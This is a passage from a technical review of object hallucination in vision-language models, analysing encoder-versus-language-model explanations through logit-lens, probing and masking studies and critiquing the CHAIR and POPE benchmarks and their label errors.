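With α = 1, this removes exactly the part of h in the direction of t. The edit removed 86.0 percent of hallucinated objects from LLaVA's descriptions but only 6.9 percent of the real ones. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 83.3 and 16.2 percent. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues suggest that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because the image tokens represent them more weakly.

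However, these results used α = 3.5 for LLaVA, which reverses the object's component instead of just erasing it. If a token has a component of 2 in the "boat" direction, the edit changes it to 2 − 7 = −5, so the token now points away from "boat". This could stop the model from saying "boat" even if it had inferred the boat from something else, such as the word "harbour" in its own description. The edit shows that image tokens can influence whether the model says the false word, but not that a trace of the object in those tokens caused the model to say it.

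### Uncertain regions and contextual priors

The amount of attention a word directs to the image only partly indicates whether the object is there. *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 4,397 real and 1,842 hallucinated object words in LLaVA's descriptions and found that the real ones directed more attention to the image in layers 5 to 18. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic difference in layers 20 to 27. The two results are compatible because they concern different layers.

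The words that the logit lens decodes also depend on the layer. In an example from Jiang, Chen and colleagues, the words decoded from image tokens in layers 5 to 18 had little to do with the corresponding image patches, while those decoded in layers 19 to 26 matched them. Failing to decode "boat" from a token in layer 10 is therefore weak evidence that the token contains no trace of a boat.

Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the most attended image tokens in layers 20 to 27. When LLaVA's output mentioned a suitcase that was in the image, these tokens decoded to fragments such as "suit" and "lug". When it mentioned a cell phone that was not in the image, the most attended tokens covered a blurry patch on the ground and did not decode to "phone". The researchers used this difference to build a detector, which takes the top word from each of the three most attended tokens and flags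 the object as absent if none of the words is similar in meaning to its name. On 500 COCO images, the detector had a precision of 79 percent and a recall of 80 percent.

The roughly 20 percent of hallucinated objects that the detector missed may be the most interesting for decoding absent objects. The detector can miss a hallucinated object when an attended token decodes to that object, as the papaya tokens did in Che and colleagues' example. The example and the miss rate suggest that such tokens exist but are not typical of false reports, at least when only the top word counts. A token that decodes to "stove" with a probability of 0.6 and to "microwave" with 0.2 counts only as "stove", although the second word might contribute to a false report of a microwave.

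To find out why LLaVA attends to these regions, Wang and colleagues masked the corresponding patches in the image and generated a new description. They divided the hallucinations into two types:

- **Visual uncertainty:** the false object disappears after masking. The masked region is often blurry or ambiguous, such as a round, ceramic-like area that LLaVA calls a bowl.
- **Contextual prior:** the false object remains, and attention moves to other regions. An example is a microwave in the description of a kitchen that has none.

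Visual uncertainty was about twice as common as a contextual prior. This roughly agrees with Che and colleagues' finding that zeroing the most attended tokens removed 74 percent of hallucinated objects.

The categories correspond only loosely to lookalikes and context. If masking a baseball removes a false glove from the description, the case counts as visual uncertainty, even though the two are linked because they often appear together. A false object can also disappear because the new description happens to cover different things. Conversely, a second lookalike elsewhere in the picture might keep the object in the description after masking. The ratio also depends on the size of the mask, since a large enough mask would hide the kitchen itself.

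The contextual cases are the closest to a boat in an empty harbour, but they do not show that image tokens contain the absent object. Wang and colleagues found that the attended tokens in these cases decode to objects that are in the picture. In a kitchen scene, for example, the tokens would decode to "stove" or "sink", and the language model would add the microwave. The language model would be inferring the microwave from context, which differs from a patch token itself giving a positive reading for the absent object.

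Their remedy for these cases adds the logit-lens scores of the most attended image token to the model's own output scores, so it relies on that token being correct. If the token decoded to "microwave", the remedy would make the hallucination more likely. Together with masking for the other type, it lowered the share of LLaVA's descriptions with a hallucinated object from 49.8 to 26.8 percent. For Qwen2-VL, a newer model that hallucinates less, the share fell from 31.4 to 24.0 percent. Because these figures combine both remedies, they only indirectly support the claim that the tokens in contextual cases are correct.

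### From a single object to its scene

Lookalikes are less of a problem in the reverse experiment, which keeps one object and removes its surroundings. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026), the group that deleted object tokens from ViT-B/32, ran this experiment in *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* with 2,392 combinations of an object and a scene. They replaced everything except the object with grey and asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 to choose the scene from eight options, such as kitchen, forest and coast.

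The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The "plausible scene" row also accepts any other scene in which the dataset contains the object.

| Question | LLaVA | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scene, full image | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Exact scene, object only | 58.6 | 53.4 |
| Plausible scene, object only | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Indoors or outdoors, object only | 93.8 | 85.0 |

Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time for the exact scene and 50 percent for indoors or outdoors. These models can therefore infer a good deal about an object's usual surroundings from the object alone. They did better with objects that appear mostly in one type of scene and with objects that are common in that scene, so their answers follow how often objects and scenes occur together. They also did better with larger objects.

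The models sometimes picked the right scene without recognising the object. When LLaVA chose the wrong name for the object, it still picked the right scene in 41.8 percent of cases, and InternVL did so in 31.0 percent. Colour and texture may be enough in some of these cases. For example, part of a mountain might suggest a mountain scene even if the model calls it something else.

To see whether the image tokens contain this information, Vilas and colleagues applied the logit lens to the pictures of single objects. In each layer, they averaged the correct scene's three highest token scores and tested whether this average predicted a correct answer. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 means no relationship. For LLaVA, the area rose from 0.67 in the first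 layer of the language model to about 0.81, and for InternVL it rose from 0.63 to 0.79.

This is some of the best evidence that image tokens can carry information about things the picture does not show, in this case the rest of a kitchen or a coast. The early signal suggests that some of this information comes from the encoder. However, both models did much better on outdoor scenes than indoor ones, which may be a confound. If words such as "coast" and "forest" also have higher logit-lens scores in general, the score would predict correct answers without reflecting anything about the particular object. Calculating the value separately for each scene would remove this effect.

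The models can also often infer a plausible scene from an object's name alone. Once LLaVA has recognised a stove, for example, its language model, Vicuna, can infer a kitchen. Given only the object's name, Vicuna chose a plausible scene in 79 percent of cases, compared with 85 percent for LLaVA with the picture. LLaVA reached 90 percent when it received the name and an average image token that contained nothing specific.

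The experiment also infers a scene from a visible object, whereas a false report involves inferring an absent object from a scene. One inference can be much stronger than the other, especially for less common objects. For example, a corkscrew is good evidence of a kitchen, but a kitchen is weak evidence that a corkscrew is in view.

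## Whether the false report starts in the encoder or the language model

Suppose LLaVA answers "yes" when asked whether there is a boat in the picture of the empty berth. The encoder may have put a trace of a boat into the patch tokens, or the tokens may represent the harbour correctly and the language model may add the boat.

### What each account predicts

If the false report starts in the encoder, a direct readout of the encoder's output, by patch decoding or a linear probe, should also give "boat". If it starts in the language model, the readout should give "no boat" while the answer is still "yes". The same model can make both kinds of error on different pictures.

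If the false report starts in the language model, it could arise in two ways. LLaVA might answer "yes" because of the question alone, for instance if "yes" was the usual answer to such questions in training. Or it might recognise water, a quay and mooring posts in the image tokens and infer a boat from them. Only the second is context inference. Running the model without an image can reveal the first but not the second, because removing the image also removes the scene.

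In an intermediate case, the patch tokens might encode that a boat is likely, which is reasonable for a harbour, and the language model might then answer with a plain "yes". The trace of the boat would start in the encoder, but the language model would introduce the false statement that a boat is present.

### CLIP's verdict on the questions LLaVA gets wrong

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP directly on questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. The questions came from POPE, which asks yes/no questions about objects in photographs, and were limited to its "random" set, where the absent objects are picked at random. For each question, they compared CLIP's embedding of the image with its embedding of a phrase such as "A photo of a boat", and counted the object as present if the similarity was high. CLIP was right on 83.01 percent of these questions. Ren and colleagues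 conclude that the encoder detects objects well even where LLaVA fails, and that the errors come mainly from the language model.

For false reports, however, the 83 percent is almost uninformative, because LLaVA's errors on these questions were mostly objects that it missed. The paper also gives CLIP's precision (83.71 percent) and recall (98.33 percent), and together the three figures determine what happened in each group. Out of every 1,000 errors:

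| LLaVA's error | CLIP: present | CLIP: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "no", object present | 803 | 14 | 817 |
| Answered "yes", object absent | 156 | 27 | 183 |

CLIP was right on 830 of them (803 + 27), while always answering "present" would have been right on 817. The 183 false reports are the only errors comparable to reporting a boat in an empty berth, and CLIP made the same mistake as LLaVA in 156 of those, or 85 percent. This suggests that the false reports start in the encoder, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

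CLIP's agreement with LLaVA's false reports is also weak evidence that they start in the encoder. Ren and colleagues don't report the similarity threshold for counting an object as present, or how CLIP scored the absent objects that LLaVA correctly rejected. If CLIP also counted about 85 percent of those as present, the threshold was too low and the agreement isn't evidence about the encoder. If it counted only 10 percent as present, the two models probably share a cause of error. The readout also used a single embedding for the whole image, while LLaVA receives the patch tokens.

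The mix of errors also depends on the test set-up. In Ren and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 confirmed only 72.8 percent of the objects that were present. In *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model of the same name and size confirmed 91.0 percent on POPE's random questions. POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so the paper's figures imply that about 61 percent of the model's errors were false reports, against 18 percent in the NoLan experiment. If CLIP performed on each group as it does in the table, it would be right on fewer than half of the errors in *Beyond Language Priors*.

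Random questions are a poor choice for studying context. A harbour scene gives no reason to expect a giraffe, so a false "yes" about a giraffe has little to do with co-occurrence. Repeating the readout on POPE's adversarial questions would be more useful, because they ask about absent objects that often appear with the ones in the picture.

### What the model answers without the image

The second argument in the NoLan paper is based on a comparison of LLaVA's output probabilities with and without the image. The difference is measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. It averaged 1.20 on questions that LLaVA answered correctly and 0.46 on those it got wrong. So when LLaVA errs, its output is on average closer to what the language model would have produced from the question alone. For example, LLaVA-1.5 reports seven dwarfs in a picture that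 shows Snow White with six, and it gives the same number without the picture.

A question about a boat suggests little about its answer, whereas the fairy tale supplies a definite number. From the text alone, the smaller LLaVA answered "yes" for 45 percent of the present objects and 50 percent of the absent ones, which is close to chance. An image that doesn't settle the answer also produces probabilities near 50 percent. A small divergence may therefore mean that the language model overrode a clear image, or that the image tokens were already ambiguous.

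Ren and colleagues then try to subtract the influence of the question. If l_m are the logits with the image and l_u those without it, the new logits are

l = l_m + α · (l_m − l_u)

Suppose the image and question together give "yes" a logit of 2.0 and "no" 1.5, while the question alone gives 1.8 and 0.5. With α = 1, "yes" becomes 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 and "no" becomes 1.5 + 1.0 = 2.5. The answer changes to "no" because the formula amplifies the shift towards "no" that the image caused.

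The paper reports precision and recall on COCO photographs, from which we can work out how often LLaVA affirmed an absent object:

| Questions | Normal answers | With subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Adversarial | 14.8% | 9.1% |

The stronger version of the method, which adjusts α for each token, removed two thirds of the false reports about random objects but less than two fifths of those about objects that fit the picture. Context inference would explain this difference, because the question alone contains no information about the scene, so subtracting its influence leaves scene-based expectations in place. The figures can't show whether those expectations arise in the encoder or in the language model.

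Part of the improvement may also come from less random answers, which would have nothing to do with language. In this comparison, LLaVA samples its answers from its output probabilities. If the question alone favours neither answer, the formula with α = 1 doubles the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits. A gap of 0.5 gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.62, and a gap of 1.0 gives 0.73, so the model gives its less likely answer less often. Consistent with this, the method reduced missed objects as well as false reports. A fair control would have the unmodified model always give its more likely answer.

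### Evidence that a model encodes but does not use

Two studies from 2026 make a more careful case that errors start in the language model, using questions about visible objects. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL for the colour, material or shape of objects in 6,074 photographs. When a model gave a wrong answer, such as "green" for a red traffic light, they tested whether the correct answer could be read from the model's image tokens.

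The probe starts from the logit lens. For each image token on the object, it computes the share of competing words that rank below the correct word. It combines these shares into one score per layer, and a small linear classifier uses the scores from all layers to predict whether evidence for the attribute is present. A second classifier tests for evidence of the object itself. Both classifiers found evidence in 84.4 percent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 percent of Qwen's.

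Since a probe can be wrong, Veikherman and colleagues derived a lower limit. Let u be the true share of errors in which the tokens contain the evidence. The errors in which the probe finds nothing include those without evidence that it correctly rejects, so

P(not detected) ≥ P(not detected | no evidence) · (1 − u)

The second probability is unknown. To replace it, the researchers added noise to the object and measured how often the probe then found nothing. They assume that it finds nothing at least this often when the evidence is truly missing, which gives

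u ≥ 1 − P(not detected) / P(not detected with noise)

For LLaVA, the probe found nothing in 15.6 percent of the errors. The published limit of 77.5 percent implies that noise raised this share to about 69 percent, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. For Qwen, the limit is 61.0 percent.

The assumption may be wrong, because the probe can also use context. Many objects have a typical colour or material, so a probe that recognises a fire engine can predict "red" without any evidence of its colour. Noise removes this shortcut because it hides the fire engine as well as the colour. The rate at which the probe finds nothing may therefore be higher on noisy images than on clear images that lack only the colour, and the true share could be below the limit.

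A result can also be positive when the correct answer isn't the strongest one in the tokens. If the correct answer is "red" but it ranks second to "green" among 11 colours, "red" still beats 90 percent of its competitors. Some errors counted as failures to use the evidence may therefore be cases where the tokens favoured the wrong colour.

As a check, the researchers increased the model's attention to the object's image tokens. This corrected 25.2 percent of the errors where the probe had found evidence and 12 percent of those where it had not. The two groups of errors evidently do differ, although about three quarters of the first group remained uncorrected.

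The other study, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* by Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue banana. It examined whether a model that answers "yellow" failed to encode the blue, or encoded it but answered from its expectation about bananas. Linear probes could read the actual attribute a tenth of the way through the language model, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.86. The probes worked about equally well whether the model's answer followed the picture or the expectation.

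Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also measured the distance between each model's internal vectors for the blue banana and those for a yellow one. On average, this distance was similar for right and wrong answers, but it differed significantly in four of the ten models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, it was 20 percent larger when the model answered correctly, which suggests that weak encoding played some part in its errors. In the other three, it was larger for wrong answers. Success correlated much more strongly with the final logits (0.847) than with the distance (0.198), as expected, since the final logits determine the answer.

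The more valuable result comes from a causal test, in which the researchers replaced the vectors for the blue banana with those from the yellow one partway through the language model. This changed 60 to 84 percent of the answers from the visible colour to the expected one in the nine models tested. Replacing only the image tokens had almost the same effect in most models, and replacing only the text tokens had almost none. The image tokens' contents therefore strongly influence the answer, so a false trace in them could cause a false report.

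Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, found a similar gap between what a model holds and what it answers. For a third of the questions about art styles in one benchmark, the correct information was present in the language model but did not reach the output. They also studied LLaVA-OneVision, a newer relative of LLaVA whose encoder was trained further together with the language model. The original encoder did better than the retrained encoder and its projector in six kinds of test, such as outlining an object or matching points between pictures. A fault in the image tokens can therefore come from joint training or the projector as well as from the encoder's original training, which makes the two accounts harder to separate.

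The results on colour don't transfer directly to the empty berth. The encoder can represent a red traffic light that the language model then fails to use, but at the berth there is no boat to represent. The nearest equivalent would be a case where the tokens clearly represent bare quay wall where a boat would lie, and the answer mentions a boat anyway. The colour results make such a case plausible, but they don't show how common it is.

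### Worse images and better encoders

Xu and colleagues argue for the other side. They degraded the input to LLaVA-1.5 or changed its encoder and measured accuracy on POPE, averaged over its three kinds of questions:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.842 |
| Noise, lower resolution or a weaker encoder | 0.739 to 0.822 |
| A stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 0.864 |

Poorer vision clearly causes errors, but these averages don't show that an encoder infers absent objects from their surroundings. They include missed objects, and errors would also rise if blurred boats were simply harder to recognise. The gain from the stronger encoder is also modest, with the error rate falling by about a seventh, from 15.8 to 13.6 percent. Swapping the encoder normally requires a new projector as well, so the comparison may not isolate the encoder's effect.

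The same interventions could test context inference if researchers counted false reports separately. Moderate noise hides a mooring post but leaves a harbour recognisable. If the model then relies more on the scene, false reports should increase much more for boats than for giraffes. If its vision just gets worse, false reports might increase for both, or the model might answer "no" more often about every object.

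The paper's two other observations are hard to attribute to either the encoder or the language model. The similarity between image and text embeddings averaged 0.158 for correct answers and −0.122 for errors, which Xu and colleagues interpret as the encoder failing to match image and text. But the errors include both false reports and missed objects. If the text names the object in question, a low similarity is a fault when the object is present but correct when it is absent. Interpreting the averages would require a breakdown by type of error.

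They also applied a variant of Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that affect an output, to 500 errors and 500 correct answers. When the object was absent, the maps for false reports were more concentrated than those for correct answers, with 6.2 percent lower entropy (a measure of spread). This fits a false report triggered by a lookalike, such as a buoy, better than one triggered by a general impression of the harbour. It also fits Che and colleagues' finding that blanking a few patches often removes a false word. But the encoder and the language model could both be responsible for the concentration.

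To reduce false reports, Xu and colleagues make small changes to an image that reverse the model's answer, then fine-tune the model to match its text to the original image and not to the altered one. Their precision and recall figures imply that this reduced false reports from 35 to 22 percent on adversarial questions, and from 14 to 11 percent on random ones. Training the model to match text to images thus helped most where the absent object fits the picture, which hints indirectly that the expectations from context were in the encoder. But the training also included a loss on the language model's answers, so the improvement does not prove this.

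### Objects reported in pure noise

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in *SHIELD*. They gave LLaVA-1.5 images of random noise and asked it POPE's random questions. It often answered "yes" for common objects such as cars, chairs and tables. They attribute these hallucinations to the encoder, which they believe produces representations of objects that dominated its training data, whatever the input.

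However, the test records only LLaVA's answers. In the NoLan experiment, the language model answered "yes" for half of the absent objects with no image, so it could produce the same result when the image tokens are meaningless. To test their explanation, Huang and colleagues would have to decode the noise images' patch tokens directly and check whether "chair" scores higher than rarer objects. Even a positive result would show a bias towards frequent objects rather than context inference, because noise contains no scene.

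One step of SHIELD, their remedy, could serve as a better test. It averages the encoder's outputs for 32 noise images and subtracts the result from the tokens of every real image. If the average contains traces of chairs and cars, subtracting it should reduce false reports of these objects more than false reports of others. All three parts of SHIELD together reduced the share of LLaVA's descriptions with a hallucinated object from 48.8 to 36.6 percent, but this headline result does not isolate the effect of the subtraction.

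SHIELD also has the model describe the image, then gives more weight to the patch tokens that resemble words in this description. Huang and colleagues expect false words to do no harm, since no token should resemble an object that is not there. But if harbour surroundings made a token resemble the false word "boat", the method would strengthen that misleading token. Schaffer and colleagues found that in CLIP the background often matches an object's name better than the object does, which is a further reason for caution.

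The researchers also found more hallucinations in images where the largest token norm was far above the average. Such outliers resemble the high-norm tokens that Darcet and colleagues described, which store information about the whole image. The link between outliers and hallucinations is a correlation, and large areas of sky or water might cause both.

### An experiment that could decide a single case

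To decide where one false report comes from, researchers would need four measurements on the same picture:

1. Remove the boat and have people confirm that no trace of it remains.
2. Run a probe for boats on the patch tokens that the encoder passes to the projector.
3. Ask the model whether there is a boat, and record the logits of "yes" and "no" as well as the answer.
4. Remove the probe's direction from the patch tokens and ask again.

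The last step can use the edit that Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues made for word directions, with the probe's weights as the direction and α = 1, which removes the "boat" component of a token without reversing it. If the model answers "yes" in step 3, there are four possible results:

| Probe | Answer after removal | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| boat | no | the trace from the encoder contributes to the false report |
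| boat | yes | the trace exists, but the model does not need it |
| no boat | yes | the language model adds the boat |
| no boat | no | the probe misses a weak trace, or the edit disturbs something else |

Both stages may contribute to the false report, so the logits matter as well as the answer. If the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 1.2 before removing the encoder's trace and by 0.5 afterward, the trace accounts for part of the difference, even though the answer is still "yes".

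The result in the first row of the table could wrongly implicate the encoder. A boat probe trained on ordinary photographs gives weight to water, so removing its direction may also remove information about the water. The language model might then stop inferring a boat because it no longer recognises a harbour. Training the probe on balanced data reduces this risk. The researchers should also check that the model still recognises the water and the quay after the edit, and that removing an unrelated direction of similar strength leaves the answer unchanged. Finally, the edit should weaken the "yes" for the original photograph, where the boat is visible. If it doesn't, the language model probably gets its information about boats from another direction.

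None of these studies combines all four measurements, but much of the material for doing so exists. Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues tried the edit, but only inside the language model, at a higher strength, and on photographs with nothing erased. Schaumlöffel and colleagues' object-removed images could supply the test cases. Each of their three models still answered "yes" for at least 56 percent of the erased objects. If that rate holds for the full set of 6,403, each model would give more than 3,500 false answers to test, before excluding those where a person can still find part of the object.

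## What CHAIR and POPE can show about context

Most published figures on object hallucination come from two tests, CHAIR and POPE. CHAIR measures how often a model's descriptions mention absent objects, and POPE measures how often a model incorrectly answers yes/no questions about objects. Both use only the model's output and the image labels, so any evidence they give about context inference is indirect.

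### Counting absent objects in captions

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. It has one version per object and one per sentence:

CHAIR_i = false object mentions / all object mentions

CHAIR_s = captions with at least one false mention / all captions

CHAIR covers only COCO's 80 object categories. A program splits each generated caption into words, makes them singular and maps synonyms to categories, so "player" becomes "person". An object counts as present if COCO's annotators outlined it or if a human-written caption for the image mentions it. Both sources are needed because the annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, and people who write captions leave out many visible objects.

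Suppose that the photograph of the harbour with the empty berth also shows a person, a bench, a car and a bird, and that four models caption it:

| Caption | Objects counted | False |
|---|---|---|
| A man sits on a bench by the water. | person, bench | none |
| A boat lies next to a parked car. | boat, car | boat |
| A quiet harbour with a crane. | none | none |
| A woman with an umbrella watches a bird and a boat. | person, umbrella, bird, boat | umbrella, boat |

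Three of the eight mentions are false, so CHAIR_i is 37.5 percent. Two of the four captions contain a false mention, so CHAIR_s is 50 percent. The third caption counts as correct even if the image contains no crane, because cranes are not among the 80 categories.

CHAIR_s depends heavily on caption length. If every mention had an independent 10 percent chance of being false, 27 percent of captions with three mentions would contain an error, compared with 65 percent of captions with ten. The captions in the 2018 study averaged nine words, and between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of them contained a hallucinated object. Researchers now usually ask for detailed descriptions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, allows up to 512 tokens. The values near 50 percent that recent papers report for LLaVA-1.5 are therefore not comparable with the 2018 values.

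A small change in the instruction can raise CHAIR scores. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the first LLaVA for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The average length rose from 64 to 91 words, CHAIR_s from 32.7 to 62.7 percent and CHAIR_i from 10.5 to 18.8 percent. The increase in CHAIR_i shows that the additional object mentions were false more often than those in the short captions. One reason may be that one false mention leads to another. Rohrbach and colleagues found captions in which mentioning an absent dog led to mentioning an absent frisbee, which CHAIR_i counts as two errors.

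### Comparing errors with an image model and a language model

Many of the false objects in the 2018 captions fit the scene. Furniture made up 20 to 50 percent of all false objects, and the dining table was the most common one for almost every model. Captions put a surfboard on a beach, a laptop with a cat and a chair with a dog. But they also put a bed in a bathroom, and dining tables are common in COCO generally. Showing that cats cause false laptops would require comparing how often captions falsely mention a laptop in pictures with and without cats.

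A different split of COCO provides better evidence. Its training and test captions share no pairs of objects, so a model trained on cats with laptops has to describe cats with other things. The share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 8.4 to 11.3 percent for TopDown, one of the stronger captioning models, and from 15.4 to 21.3 percent for a simpler one. We would expect this if the models had learned which objects go together, but they also trained on different images, which could account for part of the increase.

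To investigate the causes of the errors, Rohrbach and colleagues compared them with the predictions of two other models. The image model classifies COCO's objects using the same visual features as the captioning model. Image consistency is the probability P(w | I) that this model assigns to the false word w, given the image I. The language model predicts each word from only the preceding words of the caption. If it ranks the false word in position R, the language consistency is 1/R.

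In one example, a model generated the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" for an image with no fork. The language model's top predictions for the last word were "fork", "spoon" and "bowl", which gives "fork" a language consistency of 1. The image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, so the error matches the language model better than the image model.

The researchers then removed components from TopDown step by step, which raised CHAIR_i from 7.5 percent to as much as 18.2 percent. The versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's predictions and further from the image model's. As training progressed, errors shifted away from the language model's predictions and towards the image model's.

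This is an early form of the question of whether a false report starts in the encoder or the language model. Neither score isolates context inference, because co-occurrence between objects can raise both. The image model learned from labels for whole images, so it could predict a fork from a plate, just as a probe predicts a boat from water. The language model learned from COCO captions, in which "broccoli" and "fork" occur together partly because the objects do.

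### Three sets of questions about one harbour

Li and colleagues designed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) to avoid CHAIR's dependence on instructions and length. It consists of questions such as "Is there a boat in the image?" for 500 COCO photographs with more than three labelled objects. Each photograph has three questions about present objects and three about absent ones, which gives 3,000 questions per set. There are three sets, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

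- **Random:** any three absent objects.
- **Popular:** the three absent objects that are most common in the dataset.
- **Adversarial:** the three absent objects that appear most often with the objects in the photograph.

For the empty berth, the sets might look like this:

| Set | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Random | person, bench, car | giraffe, toaster, skis |
| Popular | person, bench, car | chair, dining table, cup |
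| Adversarial | person, bench, car | chair, handbag, boat |

Suppose a model affirms the three present objects and the boat, and answers "no" to everything else. It gets all six questions right in the random and popular sets, and five of six in the adversarial set. In the adversarial set, its precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, is 3/4, and its recall, the share of present objects it affirms, is 1. POPE's main score, F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), is therefore 0.86. Since the questions about present objects are the same in all sets, any drop in the score from one set to another comes entirely from false reports.

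The adversarial set may not include the boat. COCO's 80 categories leave out water and quays, the strongest cues for a boat, so the selection depends on how often boats appear with people, benches, cars and birds. It also counts joint appearances without correcting for how common each object is. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 photographs, 5,000 contain birds, 12,000 contain chairs and 3,000 contain boats. Chance alone would produce 600 photographs of birds with chairs and 150 of birds with boats. If the actual counts were 300 and 250, POPE would rank the chair above the boat, even though birds appear with boats more often than chance predicts and with chairs less often.

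### From random to adversarial questions

The table shows the percentage of absent objects that models said were present. The first three rows are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Li and colleagues reported. The last row is an average over the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein (2025) tested for *RePOPE*, a study of errors in POPE's labels.

| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
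| InstructBLIP | 16 | 31 | 45 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27 | 46 | 50 |
| LLaVA (first version) | 91 | 95 | 98 |
| Average of 17 later models | 2.8 | 9.1 | 14.7 |

The order is the same for each of the 17 models. Current models are clearly more likely to report an absent object if it often accompanies the objects in the picture. Context inference predicts this, but three other factors contribute to the increase.

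Object frequency could explain part of the increase in the last row, from 2.8 to 9.1 percent. Popular objects account for more than half of that increase, although they are not chosen to fit the picture. Some of their share could still come from context, since chairs and cups fit many scenes. The rise from popular to adversarial questions is more specific to co-occurrence, but it does not isolate co-occurrence, because the adversarial selection also favours common objects.

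A model's general tendency to answer "yes" also affects the size of the increase. For InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, false reports rose from 7.1 percent on random questions to 33.7 percent on adversarial ones. For PaliGemma2-3B, they rose from 0.7 to 4.3 percent. The first model seems far more susceptible to context, but it also affirmed 95.9 percent of the objects labelled as present, against 79.7 percent for the second. In both models, the odds of a false "yes", p/(1 − p), grew by a factor of about 6.6. They may therefore respond to co-occurrence equally strongly and differ only in how much evidence they need for a "yes". (PaliGemma2-3B gave just ten false answers on the random set, so its factor is imprecise.)

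The tendency to answer "yes" can also hide an effect of context. The first LLaVA answered "yes" to more than 95 percent of all questions, so context could add few more "yes" answers. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 66.7, and LLaVA scored 68.7 on random questions and 67.0 on adversarial ones. The tendency also weakens Li and colleagues' evidence that POPE is stable. They showed that LLaVA's F1 score varied little between four wordings of the question, but a model that nearly always answers "yes" will score close to 66.7 with any wording.

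The third factor is unlabelled objects. An object that usually appears with the ones in the picture is more likely to be present but unlabelled, perhaps small or half hidden. If a model correctly reports it, the report is scored as false.

### The co-occurrence analysis of 2023

Li and colleagues developed the adversarial set after studying false objects in the descriptions of four early vision-language models. For photographs with a dining table, they ranked the other categories by how often they appear with dining tables and calculated a hit ratio:

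HR_C@k = average over images of (false objects among the top k) / (all false objects)

If a description falsely mentions a fork, a cup and a horse, and the fork and cup are among the top ten, the ratio for that image is 2/3. The average ratio for the top ten was between 0.56 and 0.66. Choosing at random from the other 79 categories would give about 0.13.

Objects that often appear with dining tables are often common in general. The ten most common categories in COCO overall accounted for 42 to 55 percent of false objects. For LLaVA, objects that often appear with dining tables made up 56 percent of false objects, and the most common objects made up 46 percent. These figures come from different sets of photographs, but the small gap suggests that frequency explains much of the result. Li and colleagues attributed both patterns to the training conversations, most of which drew on COCO images.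 Their analysis covers only models from early 2023.

### Errors in POPE's labels

Two people checked all the labels for *RePOPE* and reached a joint decision on each. Of the questions with the answer "yes", 9.3 percent were wrong and 13.8 percent ambiguous. Many of the wrong ones involved a similar or related object, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. For the questions with the answer "no", the problems depended on the set:

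| Set | Object is present | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |

The annotators missed people behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player and a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Such omissions make nearly one in ten adversarial questions unsuitable for measuring false reports, compared with one in 60 random questions.

The published counts show how much this matters for InternVL2.5-26B, the model with the best average F1 score on the original labels. The correction turned about 139 "yes" questions into "no" questions in all three sets. On the random set, the model's false reports rose from 60 to 111. Only about 24 of the original "no" questions in this set changed or dropped out, so the model must have answered "yes" to between 51 and 75 of the 139. Separating these from the rest gives the following rates of false reports:

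| Absent objects | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.0% | 2–4% |
| Popular | 15.3% | 10–12% |
| Adversarial | 24.1% | 18–20% |
| Wrongly labelled as present | not counted | 37–54% |

Between a quarter and a third of the model's 361 apparent false reports on the adversarial set involved objects that were present or ambiguous. The difference between random and adversarial questions is still large, so label errors explain only part of it.

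The last row suggests that lookalikes cause false reports more readily than co-occurrence does. This agrees with the experiments in which masking a few patches removed most false words from LLaVA's descriptions. But the lookalikes in that row all misled human annotators, so they are harder than typical ones, and models trained on COCO may have learned the same mistakes. Some could also involve context, as when an annotator labelled a mouse and keyboard as a laptop.

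Neuhaus and Hein found that the correction also changed the ranking of models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place by average F1. For strong models, label errors can outnumber the model's own mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), which describes a method for speeding up multimodal models, reports 234 POPE answers that were scored as wrong after its system processed the image once. With the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and 41 were dropped as ambiguous, which left 56 wrong answers.

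### Scores from 2026

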